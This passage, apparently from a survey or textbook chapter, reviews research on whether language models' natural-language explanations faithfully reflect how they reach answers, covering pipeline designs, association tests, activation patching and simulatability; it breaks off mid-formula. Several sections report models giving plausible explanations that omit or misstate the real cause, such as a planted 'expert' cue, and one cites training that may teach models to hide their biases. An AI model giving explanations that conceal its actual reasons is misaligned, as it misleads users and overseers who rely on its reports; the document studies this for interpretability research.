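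The SBIC results show that a highly rated explanation may reveal little about the model's reasoning. Marasović and colleagues gave every inoffensive post in the training data the same explanation: "This post does not imply anything offensive." The models learned to repeat it, and the largest T5 variant scored 94.6 out of 100 on those posts, compared with 94.7 for the dataset's own explanations. The raters had good reason to accept the sentence, because it supports the label. But it is the same for every inoffensive post, so it cannot show which features of a particular post led the model to its answer.

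*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) makes the same objection to a newer training method, in which a second model judges whether an explanation supports the correct answer. The paper argues that this method favors persuasive justifications over accurate ones and may teach a model not to mention its biases.

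## Is it better to explain before answering or after?

When a model answers first, its explanation cannot have influenced the answer. Several research groups therefore tried explain-then-predict, in which the model writes the explanation first. The explanation can then influence the answer but isn't guaranteed to, and this order doesn't show why the model wrote that explanation. In experiments from 2018 to 2022, explaining first also often made the answers less accurate.

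### Five designs

Hase and colleagues classify models by two properties. A multi-task model (MT) learns to answer and to explain with the same weights, while a serial-task system (ST) passes the explanation to another model, which answers. A rationalizing model (RA) sees an answer when it writes the explanation, and a reasoning model (RE) sees only the input. These properties combine into four designs, and the strict pipeline is a fifth. For a pair of sentences from SNLI, they differ as follows:

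| Design | What the explanation depends on | What the label depends on |
|---|---|---|
| MT-RA | the sentences and the predicted label | the sentences |
| MT-RE | the sentences | the sentences |
| ST-RE | the sentences | the sentences and the explanation |
| ST-RA | the sentences and each possible label in turn | the sentences and one explanation per label |
| Strict pipeline | the sentences | the explanation |

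Given the premise that a man plays a guitar on a stage and the hypothesis that a man is sleeping, an MT-RA model answers "contradiction" and then writes, "A man cannot play a guitar while he sleeps." The explanation cannot affect the label, because the model has already produced it. The T5 models of Narang and colleagues use this design. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* calls it standard but notes that its structure does not guarantee faithfulness.

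An MT-RE model answers and explains separately, and a word in front of the input determines which it does. Again, the label doesn't depend on the explanation, and the explanation doesn't depend on the chosen label either. The model could therefore answer "neutral" and still write that a man cannot play a guitar while he sleeps, which supports "contradiction".

In an ST-RE system, one model writes the explanation, and another reads it together with the premise and the hypothesis to predict the label. The label can now depend on the explanation, but the second model could still ignore it and base the label on the word "sleeping" in the hypothesis.

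An ST-RA system writes three explanations, one supporting each label. The answering model scores each label using the two sentences and the explanation for that label, and the system outputs the highest-scoring label with its explanation. Here too, the answering model can rely on the two sentences alone and ignore the explanations.

In a strict pipeline, the answering model sees only "A man cannot play a guitar while he sleeps." No path from the sentences to the label goes around the explanation. (For a multiple-choice question, the answering model also sees the choices, but not the question.)

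A single model can also write an explanation and then an answer in one output, as in chain-of-thought. Because it still sees the input when it answers, it can answer directly from the input without relying on the explanation, just as an ST-RE system can.

If x is the input, y the answer and e the explanation, the rules of probability give

p(y | x) · p(e | x, y) = p(e | x) · p(y | x, e).

The left side describes a model that answers first, and the right side describes one that explains first. In principle, the two could produce the same answers with the same explanations equally often, so we can infer little from the order alone about how the answer and explanation are related. A strict pipeline does add a restriction. It replaces the last factor with p(y | e), so the input can affect the answer only through the explanation.

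Hase and colleagues went on to compare their four designs by simulatability, and Atanasova and colleagues tested four explanation models with counterfactual edits.

### The first comparison of the two orders

Camburu and colleagues tried both orders on e-SNLI in 2018. Their predict-then-explain model predicted 83.96% of the test labels correctly, about the same as a model that gave no explanations (84.01%). Their explain-then-predict model, a strict pipeline, predicted 81.59% correctly, or 81.71% when the explaining network had an attention mechanism that let it focus on particular words in the two sentences.

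The researchers judged 49.8% of explanations correct for the pipeline without attention and 64.27% for the pipeline with attention, compared with 34.68% for the predict-then-explain model. They concluded that when the pipeline predicts a correct label, we can be more confident that it does so for the right reasons.

But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of order. Camburu and colleagues tuned the predict-then-explain model for label accuracy, whereas they trained the pipeline's explaining network on explanations alone and selected the version with the lowest perplexity. They mention this difference when they discuss the low figure of 34.68%. The predict-then-explain model also had no attention mechanism, so the fairer comparison is with 49.8%. Each figure rests on at most 100 explanations. "Correct" here means that the explanation is a good argument for the label, so even a matched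 comparison would have measured plausibility rather than faithfulness.

Another of their results suggests that the explanations largely determined the pipeline's labels. A network that read only the human explanations got 96.83% of the labels right, compared with about 82% with generated explanations. Most of the pipeline's mistakes therefore probably came from explanations that supported the wrong label or no clear label.

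### An answering model can use an explanation without following its argument

In 2019, Rajani and colleagues built a serial system called CAGE (Commonsense Auto-Generated Explanations). GPT, an early OpenAI language model, wrote an explanation from the question and answer choices. BERT, a Google model, then read all three and picked an answer. On the development set of CoS-E v1.0, CAGE reached 72.6% accuracy, compared with 63.8% for BERT alone. Giving BERT human explanations only during training raised its accuracy to just 65.5%, so most of CAGE's gain seems to have come from having an explanation to read at test time.

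Rajani and colleagues called explaining before answering "reasoning". They gave GPT the question and the answer choices, followed by "commonsense says". In the opposite order, which they called "rationalization", they also gave it the answer, followed by "because". They argued that an explanation written after seeing the answer makes a model more interpretable but cannot count as commonsense reasoning.

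The distinction concerns only GPT's input. GPT could have computed an answer internally before generating any of its "reasoning". The higher accuracy shows that BERT used the text, but not how much.

The gain did not appear with T5. Hase and colleagues built all four of their designs from T5, and none differed significantly in accuracy from a T5 model that only answered. One possible reason is that GPT supplied knowledge that BERT lacked. That knowledge could help BERT answer even if the explanation did not describe how BERT reached its answer.

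Kunz, Jirénius and colleagues (2022), in *Human Ratings Do Not Reflect Downstream Utility*, studied the same serial design, using GPT-2 to explain and BERT to answer. They acknowledge that the design is not inherently faithful, because the label can still depend directly on the input. The design's advantage for them was that they could change the explanation before BERT answered.

BERT trained on human explanations from ECQA, where guessing among the five choices gives 20%, got 94.5% of the questions right when it also read human explanations at test time. With GPT-2's explanations it got 25.3%, below the 33.8% of a BERT model that had no explanations. It had learned to depend on the explanations, even when they were bad. Further training on GPT-2's explanations raised its accuracy to 46.0%. On e-SNLI, BERT did worse with generated explanations even after this training, getting 86.6% with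 them and 89.8% without any.

Kunz and colleagues then used explanations from a different GPT-2 model, which had learned both to answer and to explain. Human raters found valid reasoning in only 10.7% of its ECQA explanations, compared with 28.5% for the model that had only learned to explain. BERT did about equally well with both sets of explanations, at 46.8% and 46.0%.

One question asks how an archaeologist felt on seeing artifacts that he knew were fake, and BERT had to judge the wrong choice "painful memories". The explanation-only model wrote, "Painful memories is not a feeling." The other model wrote, "A person who is in fear of being embarrassed is called a bad person." This is off topic, but Kunz and colleagues suggest that words like "embarrassed" might still help BERT by hinting at other answers. They did not test this. If they are right, the explanation influences the answer,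 but a reader would misunderstand how.

### NILE writes an argument for every label

*NILE* describes a serial system that generates one explanation per label. It uses three copies of GPT-2, each trained on the human explanations for a single label. For the guitar pair, one copy generates an explanation for why the man is asleep, another for why he cannot be, and the third for why the premise leaves it open. RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, then scores the labels using these explanations. The system was designed to choose a label because of its explanation, and to let researchers check this by altering the explanations.

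The researchers first erased the explanations. In one variant, RoBERTa received the two sentences and all three explanations as a single text. It predicted 91.7% of the validation labels correctly with the explanations and 91.2% without them. RoBERTa evidently predicted the labels directly from the two sentences, which this variant allowed it to do.

Two other variants process each explanation separately, alongside the two sentences. Erasing the explanations in these variants reduced accuracy to 33.8%. This drop follows from the design, because without the explanations RoBERTa gets identical inputs for the three labels and cannot tell them apart. It is therefore weaker evidence of reliance than it seems.

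They therefore tried a subtler change, replacing each explanation with a random one for the same label from another item. The contradiction explanation for the guitar pair might now be about a dog that cannot run and sit at the same time. A system that relied on the arguments in the explanations should do badly with these, but accuracy fell only from 91.6% to 88.1% in one variant and 89.6% in the other. RoBERTa apparently used the phrasing to identify which label an explanation was for, then used the two sentences to predict whether that label was right.

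To prevent this, the researchers added training examples in which the right explanation had to score higher than random explanations for the same label. After this training, the same replacement lowered accuracy from about 91% to 35.3% in one variant and 31.6% in the other, so the training had made the system rely on explanations that fit the item. Later work on faithful explanations also pursues changes to training.

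Even after the added training, RoBERTa may not evaluate the arguments in the explanations. A random explanation usually mentions people and activities that aren't in the sentences, so RoBERTa could reject it just because the words don't match. *NILE* acknowledges that this training leaves room for other biases.

A comparison system in the same study chose a label from the two sentences alone and then output the explanation GPT-2 had written for that label, so its answers did not depend on the explanations. Annotators judged about 90% of its explanations for correct labels to be correct, the same as for the full system, so the ratings did not show how differently the two systems used their explanations.

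### What a strict pipeline loses

A strict pipeline removes the direct path from input to answer, but it works well only if the explanations are sufficient. An explanation e is sufficient if, given e, the input x adds no information about the answer y, so that p(y | x, e) equals p(y | e).

Camburu and colleagues give an example where someone who sees only the explanation cannot tell which label it supports. "A woman is a person" correctly explains both why "A woman is in the park" entails "A person is in the park" and why it contradicts "There is no person in the park".

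Wiegreffe and colleagues measured how often explanations are sufficient. They trained one T5 model to choose the answer from a human explanation alone and another to choose it from the human explanation and the input together. They also gave the explanation-only reader two kinds of generated explanations, from a joint model that writes its label first and from a pipeline's explaining model. The table shows the percentage of correct answers:

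| What the reader sees | e-SNLI | CoS-E v1.0 | CoS-E v1.11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human explanation and input | 98.72 | 90.42 | 80.84 |
| Human explanation | 97.67 | 84.84 | 68.63 |
| Joint model's explanation | 90.52 | 62.00 | 53.15 |
| Pipeline's explanation | 89.11 | 53.47 | 45.45 |

Adding the input to the human explanations raised accuracy by 1.05 points on e-SNLI, 5.58 on CoS-E v1.0 and 12.21 on CoS-E v1.11, so human explanations are often not enough to answer commonsense questions. Rajani and colleagues had found almost the same gap on v1.0 with BERT, which scored 84.5% without the question and 89.8% with it. Wiegreffe and colleagues attribute the small gap on e-SNLI to that dataset's instructions to annotators, which asked for self-contained explanations.

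Some of the gap on version 1.11 probably comes from bad explanations. Hase and colleagues estimate that about 20% of the explanations come from a small set of duplicates unrelated to their questions, which is more than the three phrases that Wiegreffe and Marasović counted. A reader who has only one of these duplicates to go on must guess among five choices, while a T5 model that sees just the question and the choices gets 61.75% right. If the duplicates are equally common in the validation set, they account for about 8 of the 12 points. The remaining gap of about 4 points is somewhat smaller than the one on version 1.0.

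The reader also scored 8.53 points lower with the pipeline's explanations than with the joint model's on version 1.0. Wiegreffe and colleagues argue that an explanation must explain a particular answer. A pipeline's explaining model must therefore predict the answer implicitly, although it never trains on answers. The joint model trains on answers and writes its label before it explains.

The joint model's advantage may be partly trivial, because its explanation can repeat the label. For example, "Having fun is the only thing that people are trying to do" states the answer to the hamburger question without giving a reason. The joint model got 64.84% of version 1.0 right, and the reader recovered nearly as many correct answers from its explanations alone. The explanations therefore predict the label well, but this isn't evidence that they describe how the model chose it.

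The last row of the table also gives the accuracy of the whole pipeline, since the reader is its answering model. A T5 model that only answers got 90.95% on e-SNLI and 69.16% on CoS-E v1.0, with half as many parameters as the pipeline. The pipeline therefore loses about 16 points on CoS-E, which is a good reason to avoid it there. Its loss on e-SNLI is under 2 points, which someone might accept in exchange for a real guarantee of faithfulness.

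### Is a pipeline faithful by construction?

Researchers have called pipelines faithful by construction because the answering model receives only the explanation as input. This is true of the answering model, but the explaining model may determine the answer before it writes anything and then produce text that conveys that answer. In that case, the explanation need not contain the reason for the answer.

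Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, make this argument about extractive systems, in which a selector marks words in the input and a predictor receives only the marked words. Their example is the film review "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short." Suppose the selector has learned to associate "Iran" with negative reviews. It classifies this review as negative but passes on the word "disappointed", because human annotators would have marked that word. The predictor then labels the review negative. The explanation accurately shows the predictor's input, but the label would have been positive if the review had been about Hawaii.

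Jacovi and Goldberg describe such a system as "predict-select-predict", since a hidden prediction comes before the visible steps. The positions of the marks can even reveal the answer without the words. Jacovi and Goldberg trained a separate network to predict several systems' decisions from these positions alone. It correctly predicted 69.11% of one system's decisions on film reviews, where chance is 50%. They acknowledge that this doesn't prove the system's own predictor used the positions, but nothing in the design prevents it from doing so.

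*NILE* raises the same objection to free-text pipelines. The explaining model has to infer the correct label before it can explain it, and human explanations for different labels have recognizably different forms, so the answering model only has to recognize the form to predict the label.

In the guitar example, an explaining model with the "sleeping" habit could work like this:

1. It finds the word "sleeping" in the hypothesis and settles on contradiction.
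2. It fills in the usual pattern for that label with a phrase from each sentence: "A man cannot play a guitar while he sleeps."
3. The answering model sees "cannot" and "while" and outputs contradiction.

The explanation caused the final label, but the system would have given the same label if the premise had been about a man asleep in bed. It would just have written a different explanation, possibly a false one.

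The answering model cannot detect such errors because it is not given the two sentences. If the explanation were "A man cannot ride a horse while he sleeps", the model would presumably still answer contradiction, even though there is no horse in the premise. In this respect a strict pipeline is worse than NILE, whose answering model can compare the explanation with the sentences.

Training the explaining and answering models separately keeps them from developing a private code. They can develop one when trained together, because any signal that helps the answering model also improves the system's score. In the pipelines of Camburu, Wiegreffe and their colleagues, the explaining model learned only to imitate human explanations and got no feedback from the answering model. But those human explanations already reveal the label through their form, so the label can leak even without a private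 code.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that a selector could work as a neutral summarizer only if it had no access to the task, and they knew of no system that met this condition. A model that imitates free-text explanations is even further from meeting it, because the annotators who wrote them were arguing for a label they already knew.

A strict pipeline guarantees only that the answering model used the explanation and nothing else about the input. This is useful for experiments, because if someone edits the explanation and the answer changes, the edit must have caused the change. But it doesn't show a user why the system reached its conclusion, since part or all of that process may have happened before the explanation. Predict-then-explain lacks even this guarantee, but it can still produce faithful explanations, because an explanation can accurately report what caused an answer without having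 caused it.

Jacovi and Goldberg propose answering first and being open about doing so. The predictor produces an answer from the full text, the selector marks words that support it, and a final check confirms that the predictor gives the same answer from those words alone. The marked words count as evidence for the answer, not as a complete account of its causes. The check requires a predictor that can also work from the explanation alone, so it would be harder to apply to the CoS-E explanations that are not sufficient.

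### The order in newer models

*Evaluating Explanation-Driven Vision-Language Reasoning via Generation Order Interventions* (Liang, Rippe and colleagues, 2026) compared explaining before answering with explaining after in two vision-language models, Qwen-2.5-VL and LLaVA-1.5, each with about 7 billion parameters. The instructions were otherwise identical, and the models received the image and the text in both cases. One task was e-SNLI-VE, a version of e-SNLI with an image as the premise.

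Before fine-tuning, the order could matter a great deal. On contradictions, Qwen had an F1 score (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms) of 79.2 when it explained first and 52.1 when it answered first. It gave the same answer in both orders for only 58.1% of these items. Some of the difference may be due to formatting, since Qwen more often wrote something other than an allowed answer when it explained first.

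The researchers then fine-tuned both models on 100,000 examples with explanations, which Qwen had generated from the correct labels. The gap on contradictions nearly disappeared, with scores of 87.4 for explaining first and 88.4 for answering first, and Qwen's answers now agreed for 93.5% of the items. Answering first was slightly better for every label in both models, by 1.0 to 5.0 points. It had also given a small accuracy advantage in the much smaller models of 2018.

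Liang and colleagues take it as a sign of faithfulness when a model gives the same answer whether it explains before or after answering. They argue that the order should make little difference if the explanation reflects the model's actual reasoning. But the two answers will also agree if the model ignores its explanation in both orders. For example, in a test where the caption matched the second of two images, LLaVA gave the same answer in both orders 98.7% of the time but was right only 0.8% of the time, because it almost always picked the first image.

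After fine-tuning, LLaVA could also give a correct answer with an explanation that supported a different one. Asked what some orange vehicles at an airport were for, it correctly answered "air traffic" whether it answered before or after explaining. But when it answered first, it then explained that the vehicles were passenger shuttles.

The disagreement before fine-tuning is easier to interpret than the agreement after it. If formatting does not account for the gap, writing an explanation first must have changed some of Qwen's answers. The later agreement could mean that the explanations had come to match how the model reached its answers, or that they had stopped affecting the answers. One way to find out would be to alter the explanation before the model answers, as in the tests of NILE.

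## Do the answer and the explanation come from the same computation?

A self-rationalizing model uses one network to produce both the answer and the explanation, but the two could come from largely separate computations inside it. An explanation can be faithful only if there is a dependence between the computations that produce the answer and those that produce the explanation, which is called label–rationale association.

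Suppose half of a network labels pairs of sentences, the other half writes explanations, and the halves share nothing. If someone replaced the labeling half with one that just looks for the word "sleeping", every explanation would stay the same. So the explanations could give the real reason for a label only by luck.

An association between the label and the explanation is not enough for faithfulness. A model could produce its label first and then generate an argument for it, so that the explanation depends on the label but not on how the model reached it. T5 could easily work this way because it writes its label before its explanation.

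Wiegreffe and colleagues ran their two tests of association, robustness equivalence and feature importance agreement, on their T5 models for e-SNLI and the two versions of CoS-E.

### Robustness equivalence

T5 represents each input token as an embedding, which is a list of numbers. The researchers added random noise to these numbers, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance σ². They then raised the variance to see whether the answer and the explanation broke down at the same level of noise. There are four possible outcomes:

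| | Explanation holds up | Explanation breaks down |
|---|---|---|
| Answer holds up | Consistent with association | Evidence against association |
| Answer breaks down | Evidence against association | Consistent with association |

For the question about eating a hamburger with friends, the model's output changed as follows:

| Variance of the noise | Answer | Rest of the output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 5 | "have fun" | "having fun is the only thing that people are trying to do" |
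| 10 | "have fun" | "eating a hamburger with friends is fun" |
| 15 | "have fun" | Nearly the original explanation, with a mention of the hamburger added |
| 20 | No valid answer | Pieces of the question, then "a hamburger is a hamburger" |
| 25 | No valid answer | "is the only thing that is", then a row of quotation marks |
| 30 | No valid answer | "a indigestion:" again and again |
| 35 | No valid answer | The letter "a" and a row of accent marks |

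Up to a variance of 15, the wording of the explanation changes but still supports the answer "have fun". At 20, both the answer and the explanation stop making sense.

The same thing happened on CoS-E v1.0, where label accuracy dropped most between variances of 15 and 20 and explanation quality was lowest at 20. On e-SNLI, most of the change in the labels came between 15 and 30. Wiegreffe and colleagues concluded that the association was strong on all three datasets.

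### How the test scores explanations

Labels are easy to score, but the researchers also needed a number for the quality of thousands of explanations. They used two more T5 models as readers and defined

quality = accuracy of a reader with the input and the explanation − accuracy of a reader with the input alone.

Both readers try to predict the dataset's correct label. The more usual target is the label the first model predicted, but under heavy noise that model often produces no valid label.

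Human explanations score 21.26 on CoS-E v1.0 because they make the reader much more accurate. The T5 model's explanations score −6.21 even without noise. The model gets about a third of these questions wrong, and an explanation that supports a wrong answer can mislead the reader.

The score therefore mixes the quality of the explanation with the accuracy of the label. Wiegreffe and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, and it is a serious one for this test. If noise flips a label from right to wrong, the quality score will tend to fall even if the new explanation fits the new label perfectly. So the two curves fall together partly because both depend on label accuracy.

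The quality score also rises again as the variance goes above 20, even though the explanations don't improve. Wiegreffe and colleagues think the reader stops using the explanations once they become gibberish, so its accuracy returns to what it would be with the input alone. In the hamburger example, the repeated "indigestion" at a variance of 30 points the reader to a wrong choice, but the accent marks at 35 don't suggest any choice. The researchers therefore count all explanations at variances beyond the score's lowest point as broken.

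### A model that makes up its reasons could pass

With a little noise, the model that answers based on the word "sleeping" but mentions the guitar in its explanation can still recognize both "sleeping" and "guitar", so neither its answer nor its explanation gets much worse. With a lot of noise, it can recognize neither word, and both get much worse. The model therefore passes the test even though its explanation is unfaithful.

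T5's design makes this result likely. T5 has an encoder that processes the input and a decoder that writes the label and the explanation. Both rely on the encoder, so noise that ruins the encoder's output will ruin both.

The collapse at high noise also seems quite general. Label accuracy falls to zero, although guessing among three choices would give about 33%. The model stops writing the word "explanation" between its label and its explanation, and the researchers count the label as wrong when that word is missing. For a question about communicating with a boss, the output at a variance of 20 still begins with the correct answer, "transfer of information", but the rest just repeats that phrase.

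Another example that Wiegreffe and colleagues print asks what a computer might cause for someone who uses it to talk to their granddaughter. The model wrongly answered "stress" and explained that "a computer is used to communicate with a granddaughter", which is no reason for stress. The answer and explanation both held up until 15 and broke down at 20, so this item passes even though the explanation doesn't support the answer.

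Another question was where a man who watches the game on Saturday would have air conditioning installed. The model answered "house" until the variance reached 20, when it switched to "movie theatre" and gave the explanation "movie theatre is the only option that is not a movie". The explanation became nonsensical along with the answer. This shows an association between the two, but we would also expect it if the model generates an explanation to support whatever label it has just written.

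A comparison with separate models would make the test more informative. Wiegreffe and colleagues had already trained one T5 model that only answered and another that only explained, but they did not report this comparison. If the separate models' performance also collapsed between 15 and 20, the joint model's answers and explanations collapsing together would be poor evidence that they share a computation.

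Even a failed test would not be conclusive, because an explanation has many more tokens than a label and may need more detail from the input. Noise could therefore degrade a faithful explanation before it affects the label.

### Feature importance agreement

The other test checks whether the input words that matter for the label also matter for the explanation. Wiegreffe and colleagues estimated how much each word matters from gradients, which measure how strongly a tiny change in an embedding would change the output. For the input token with embedding xᵢ, the importance is

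a(i) = Σₖ ‖∂ℓₖ/∂xᵢ‖₁.

Here ℓₖ is the model's raw score for the k-th output token, and ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the numbers inside. Summing over only the label's tokens gives the importance of input token i for the label, and summing over the explanation's tokens gives its importance for the explanation.

The researchers then used these values as follows:

1. They masked the 10% of input tokens that mattered most for the label, in both the training and the test items.
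2. They trained a new model on the masked items and measured the quality of its explanations.
3. They compared this with a model trained on items in which they had masked random tokens.
4. They repeated the procedure with 20% and 30% of the tokens.

They also did the reverse, masking the tokens that mattered most for the explanation and measuring label accuracy.

On all three datasets, masking the tokens important for either the label or the explanation harmed the other output more than masking random tokens did. Masking the tokens important for the explanation lowered label accuracy, though less than masking those important for the label. Wiegreffe and colleagues again concluded that the model's labels and explanations are associated.

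This test is easy to pass because random tokens include many words like "the" and "a", which matter little for either output. Two separate networks would probably both rely on the content words, so they could pass too. The researchers also required a clear difference from random masking in only one of the two directions.

The model that relies on "sleeping" would probably pass the test too. Its label and its explanation both depend on that word, and the test requires only more overlap than chance, so the mismatch over "guitar" would not make it fail. In the hamburger example, the label depended heavily on the answer choice "have fun", while the explanation depended more evenly on the whole input, with peaks at words such as "trying".

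The quality score is a problem here too. Masking the words that matter for the label makes the new model answer wrongly more often. Its explanations then support wrong answers, which lowers their quality score even if they don't otherwise depend on the masked words. The reverse test avoids this problem because it measures label accuracy directly.

Retraining lets the new model adapt to inputs with missing words, but it further weakens the evidence because the researchers measure a different model from the one whose gradients they computed. A drop in performance shows that the masked words contain information useful for the other output, but not that the original model used the same computation for both outputs.

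The importance values are also uncertain. The researchers tried a common variant that multiplies each gradient by the embedding, and it did about as well as the original method on a test of whether masking the chosen words hurt label accuracy. But the two methods shared only 17% of the tokens in their top 10%, and 31% in their top 30%.

*Knowledge-Grounded Self-Rationalization via Extractive and Natural Language Explanations* (2021) applied both tests to RExC, a system that also uses snippets of commonsense knowledge, and RExC passed them on every dataset. These results would be stronger evidence if a model known to make up its reasons had failed the tests, but Wiegreffe and colleagues didn't include such a model.

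They claim only that the results are a "necessary sanity check" and a sign that T5 has the potential to produce faithful explanations. The results are evidence against the possibility that the model's answers and explanations react to the input in completely different ways, but they do little to show whether the explanations give the real reasons for the answers.

### FRAME and the problem of measuring consistency

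In *FRAME*, Chan, Nie and colleagues (2022) examined four scores for how consistent an explanation is with a label, including the quality score that Wiegreffe and colleagues had used. They started with an explanation that only repeats the predicted label. For example, if the model answers "have fun", the explanation is also "have fun". No explanation could be more consistent with the label, so the scores can be checked against this one.

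Chan and colleagues set three requirements for a good score. It should be highest for this bare label. It should change when the meaning of the explanation changes, but not when only the wording does. And the score for the bare label should stay about the same however accurate the original model is.

None of the existing scores met all three requirements. Chan and colleagues blamed pretraining, because a reader that already knows a lot can often answer without the explanation, which hides what the explanation contributes. They proposed a new score whose readers start from random weights and learn to predict the original model's labels instead of the correct ones. The table compares it with the score that Wiegreffe and colleagues used. The "gap" is the difference between the bare label's score on items that the original model got right and on items it got wrong, which should be close to zero:

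| Dataset | Earlier score: bare label | Earlier score: gap | New score: bare label | New score: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | −1.70 | 20.18 | 54.77 | 1.85 |
| CoS-E v1.0 | 17.93 | 27.56 | 23.83 | 5.37 |
| CoS-E v1.11 | 21.16 | 22.61 | 23.48 | 6.28 |

On e-SNLI, giving the reader the predicted label did not reliably help it predict that label, and the result varied widely, with a standard deviation of 8.25 over three runs. The large gaps support the objection to robustness equivalence, because the earlier score depended on whether the label was right even when the explanation matched the label exactly.

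The earlier score did better at detecting changes of meaning. When Chan and colleagues changed what the explanation meant, the earlier score moved by more than 80 points on both versions of CoS-E, compared with about 26 points for the new score.

They also tested the idea on people. Five annotators acted as readers for 50 CoS-E questions, once in normal English and once with every letter replaced by the next one in the alphabet, so "hello" became "ifmmp". The code kept the annotators from using what they already knew, much like starting a network from random weights. The bare label scored 51.6 in normal English and 71.6 in code.

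A better score of this kind still wouldn't measure faithfulness, because the bare label gets the highest score by design but doesn't show how the model reached its answer. Chan and colleagues conclude that consistency with the label cannot capture faithfulness on its own, and that research should move beyond it.

### Activation patching in larger models

Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2025) later intervened inside the network in *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, which first appeared in 2024. They used activation patching on Google's Gemma-2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. Their items came from CoS-E, e-SNLI and ComVE, but they prompted the models to explain their answers instead of training them on the human explanations. Because the results are about general-purpose models, they bear only indirectly on models trained to imitate human explanations.

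Activations are the numbers that a network computes between its input and output. In activation patching, researchers run the model on an original input and on an altered one, then copy activations from one run into the other and see how the output changes. Yeo and colleagues used this method, altering the input by replacing tokens with others of the same length. They measured which activations mattered for the answer and which for the explanation, and treated close agreement between the two as a sign of faithfulness.

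They avoided Gaussian noise because it can disrupt the model's ability to do the task at all, instead of removing one piece of information. The same objection applies to robustness equivalence, where the model stops producing output even in the right format.

Models with alignment tuning, which is further training to follow instructions and human preferences, tended to give more plausible explanations that were also more faithful by this measure. But the measure shares a weakness with feature importance agreement. The invented explanation about the guitar also relies on the word "sleeping", so the activations for that word could matter for both the answer and the explanation.

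Activation patching also works when a model reasons before it answers. *Bypassing the Rationale* (2026) replaces the activations at the reasoning tokens with activations from a run without reasoning, then compares the drop in the answer's log-probability with the drop from patching random positions. This comparison is needed because the method counts any rise in probability as a drop of zero, so random variation alone would produce a positive average.

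### Is the stated reason present inside the model?

Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues (2025) object in *NeuroFaith* that comparing importance values can show only that the same parts of a network contributed to the answer and the explanation, not what information those parts contained. They therefore looked inside the model for the particular reason the explanation gives.

One of their tasks requires two steps of reasoning. To name the home country of the director of the film *Persona*, a model can first work out that the director is Ingmar Bergman and then that Bergman was Swedish. If the explanation mentions Bergman, the researchers use a technique called Patchscopes to turn the activations at the film's title into a description in words. If Bergman's name appears in that description, they count the explanation as faithful.

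For correct answers, the share of faithful explanations ranged from 48.4% in the 2-billion-parameter Gemma-2 model to 68.8% in the 27-billion-parameter one. Even in the largest model, nearly a third of the explanations named an intermediate step that the researchers could not find. Bhan and colleagues suggest that the models sometimes take a shortcut, for example by linking *Persona* directly to Sweden. The explanation would then be factually correct but would not describe how the model reached its answer. Patchscopes may also have missed some intermediate steps that were there.

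Finding the name doesn't prove that the model used it, either. In a second task, classifying news articles and legal documents, Bhan and colleagues used a stronger test, removing each concept named in the explanation from the model's activations and checking whether the probability of its answer changed. For correct answers, the average share of named concepts whose removal changed the probability ranged from 53.0% to 96.0%, depending on the model and the dataset. Larger models did not consistently score higher. On news articles, the 9-billion-parameter Gemma-2 model scored 96.0% and the 27-billion-parameter one 74.0%.

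Bhan and colleagues also used an extension of Zaman and Srivastava's approach of changing facts to compare their method with feature importance agreement and a test that edits the input. Their method did better in 6 of 9 settings, which is encouraging but far from decisive. Sun notes that such methods still depend on assumptions about which activations and concepts matter.

### A cause planted by the experimenter

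Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, studied explanations of answers whose cause was known. Each multiple-choice question came with the sentence "A domain expert reviewing this question concluded that the answer is (X)", where X was always wrong. In three models with about 2 to 8 billion parameters, this cue raised the rate of answering X by 64 to 68 percentage points. The models then explained their answers but rarely mentioned the expert.

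A model could still use the cue while writing an explanation that omits it. To test this, Eftekharizadeh copied activations from the run in which a model answered into the run in which it explained. This shifted the model's prediction for the first word of its explanation by 0.194 on the study's scale. Activations from a run in which the expert had named a different option shifted it by 0.189, so nearly all of the effect came from inserting activations at all, whichever option the expert had named. The shift is therefore weak evidence that the explanation reuses the computation behind the answer.

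Another experiment looked for a pattern in the activations that indicated which option the expert had named. The pattern was easy to find, and in Meta's Llama-3.2-3B it accounted for about 95% of the relevant variation. Removing it affected the explanation only about 0.28% as much as changing the cue itself, but more than removing a random pattern with similar statistical properties.

Eftekharizadeh then repeated the procedure with the options scrambled, so that the pattern no longer represented what the expert had said. Removing this pattern still produced 61% to 76% of the effect. If the random pattern had been the only comparison, the result would have looked like evidence that the explanation used the cue.

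A fourth model, Llama-3.2-1B, met the study's criterion on one measure, but the change to its activations was roughly 3 to 12 times as large as in the control conditions, which could explain the result. Eftekharizadeh concludes that these experiments neither show nor rule out that the explanations use the cue.

The feature importance agreement test used only random masking as a baseline, and the scrambled control suggests a better one. Researchers could train a separate model that only writes explanations, then mask the words most important to that model in the original model's input. If this lowered the original model's label accuracy as much as masking the words most important to its own explanations, the overlap would come from the task and would not be evidence of a shared computation.

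## Do the explanations help an observer predict the model?

Tests with an observer measure simulatability, which is how well a person or a second model can predict a model's answers. Here the observer can use the model's explanations. These tests need only what a user can see, while tests of association require access to the model's gradients or activations. A faithful explanation should make the model easier to predict, but an explanation can also help the observer just by giving away the answer.

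### Label leakage

The T5 model's explanation for the hamburger question only restated its answer, "have fun". An observer who reads it will correctly predict that answer but learn nothing about why the model chose it. This is label leakage, which occurs when an observer can guess the answer from the explanation alone.

Hase and colleagues estimated with a T5 observer that human explanations leak the label about 97% of the time in e-SNLI and 85% in CoS-E. Wiegreffe and colleagues got nearly the same figures when they tested whether human explanations are sufficient, because the two tests measure almost the same thing. Sufficient explanations help a strict pipeline, but in a test with an observer they make it hard to tell whether the explanation contributes anything besides the answer.

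Leakage is not a fault in itself, because most good arguments reveal their conclusion. "A man cannot play a guitar while he sleeps," for example, gives away the label because it argues for contradiction. Hase and colleagues therefore included leaking explanations in their measure but tried to prevent them from dominating it.

### The leakage-adjusted score

Their measure is leakage-adjusted simulatability, or LAS. For item i, let xᵢ be the input, ŷᵢ the model's answer and eᵢ its explanation. Write 1[ŷᵢ | xᵢ, eᵢ] for a number that is 1 if the observer correctly predicts ŷᵢ from xᵢ and eᵢ, and 0 otherwise. The effect of the explanation on this item is

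gᵢ = 1[ŷᵢ | xᵢ, eᵢ] − 1[ŷᵢ | xᵢ].

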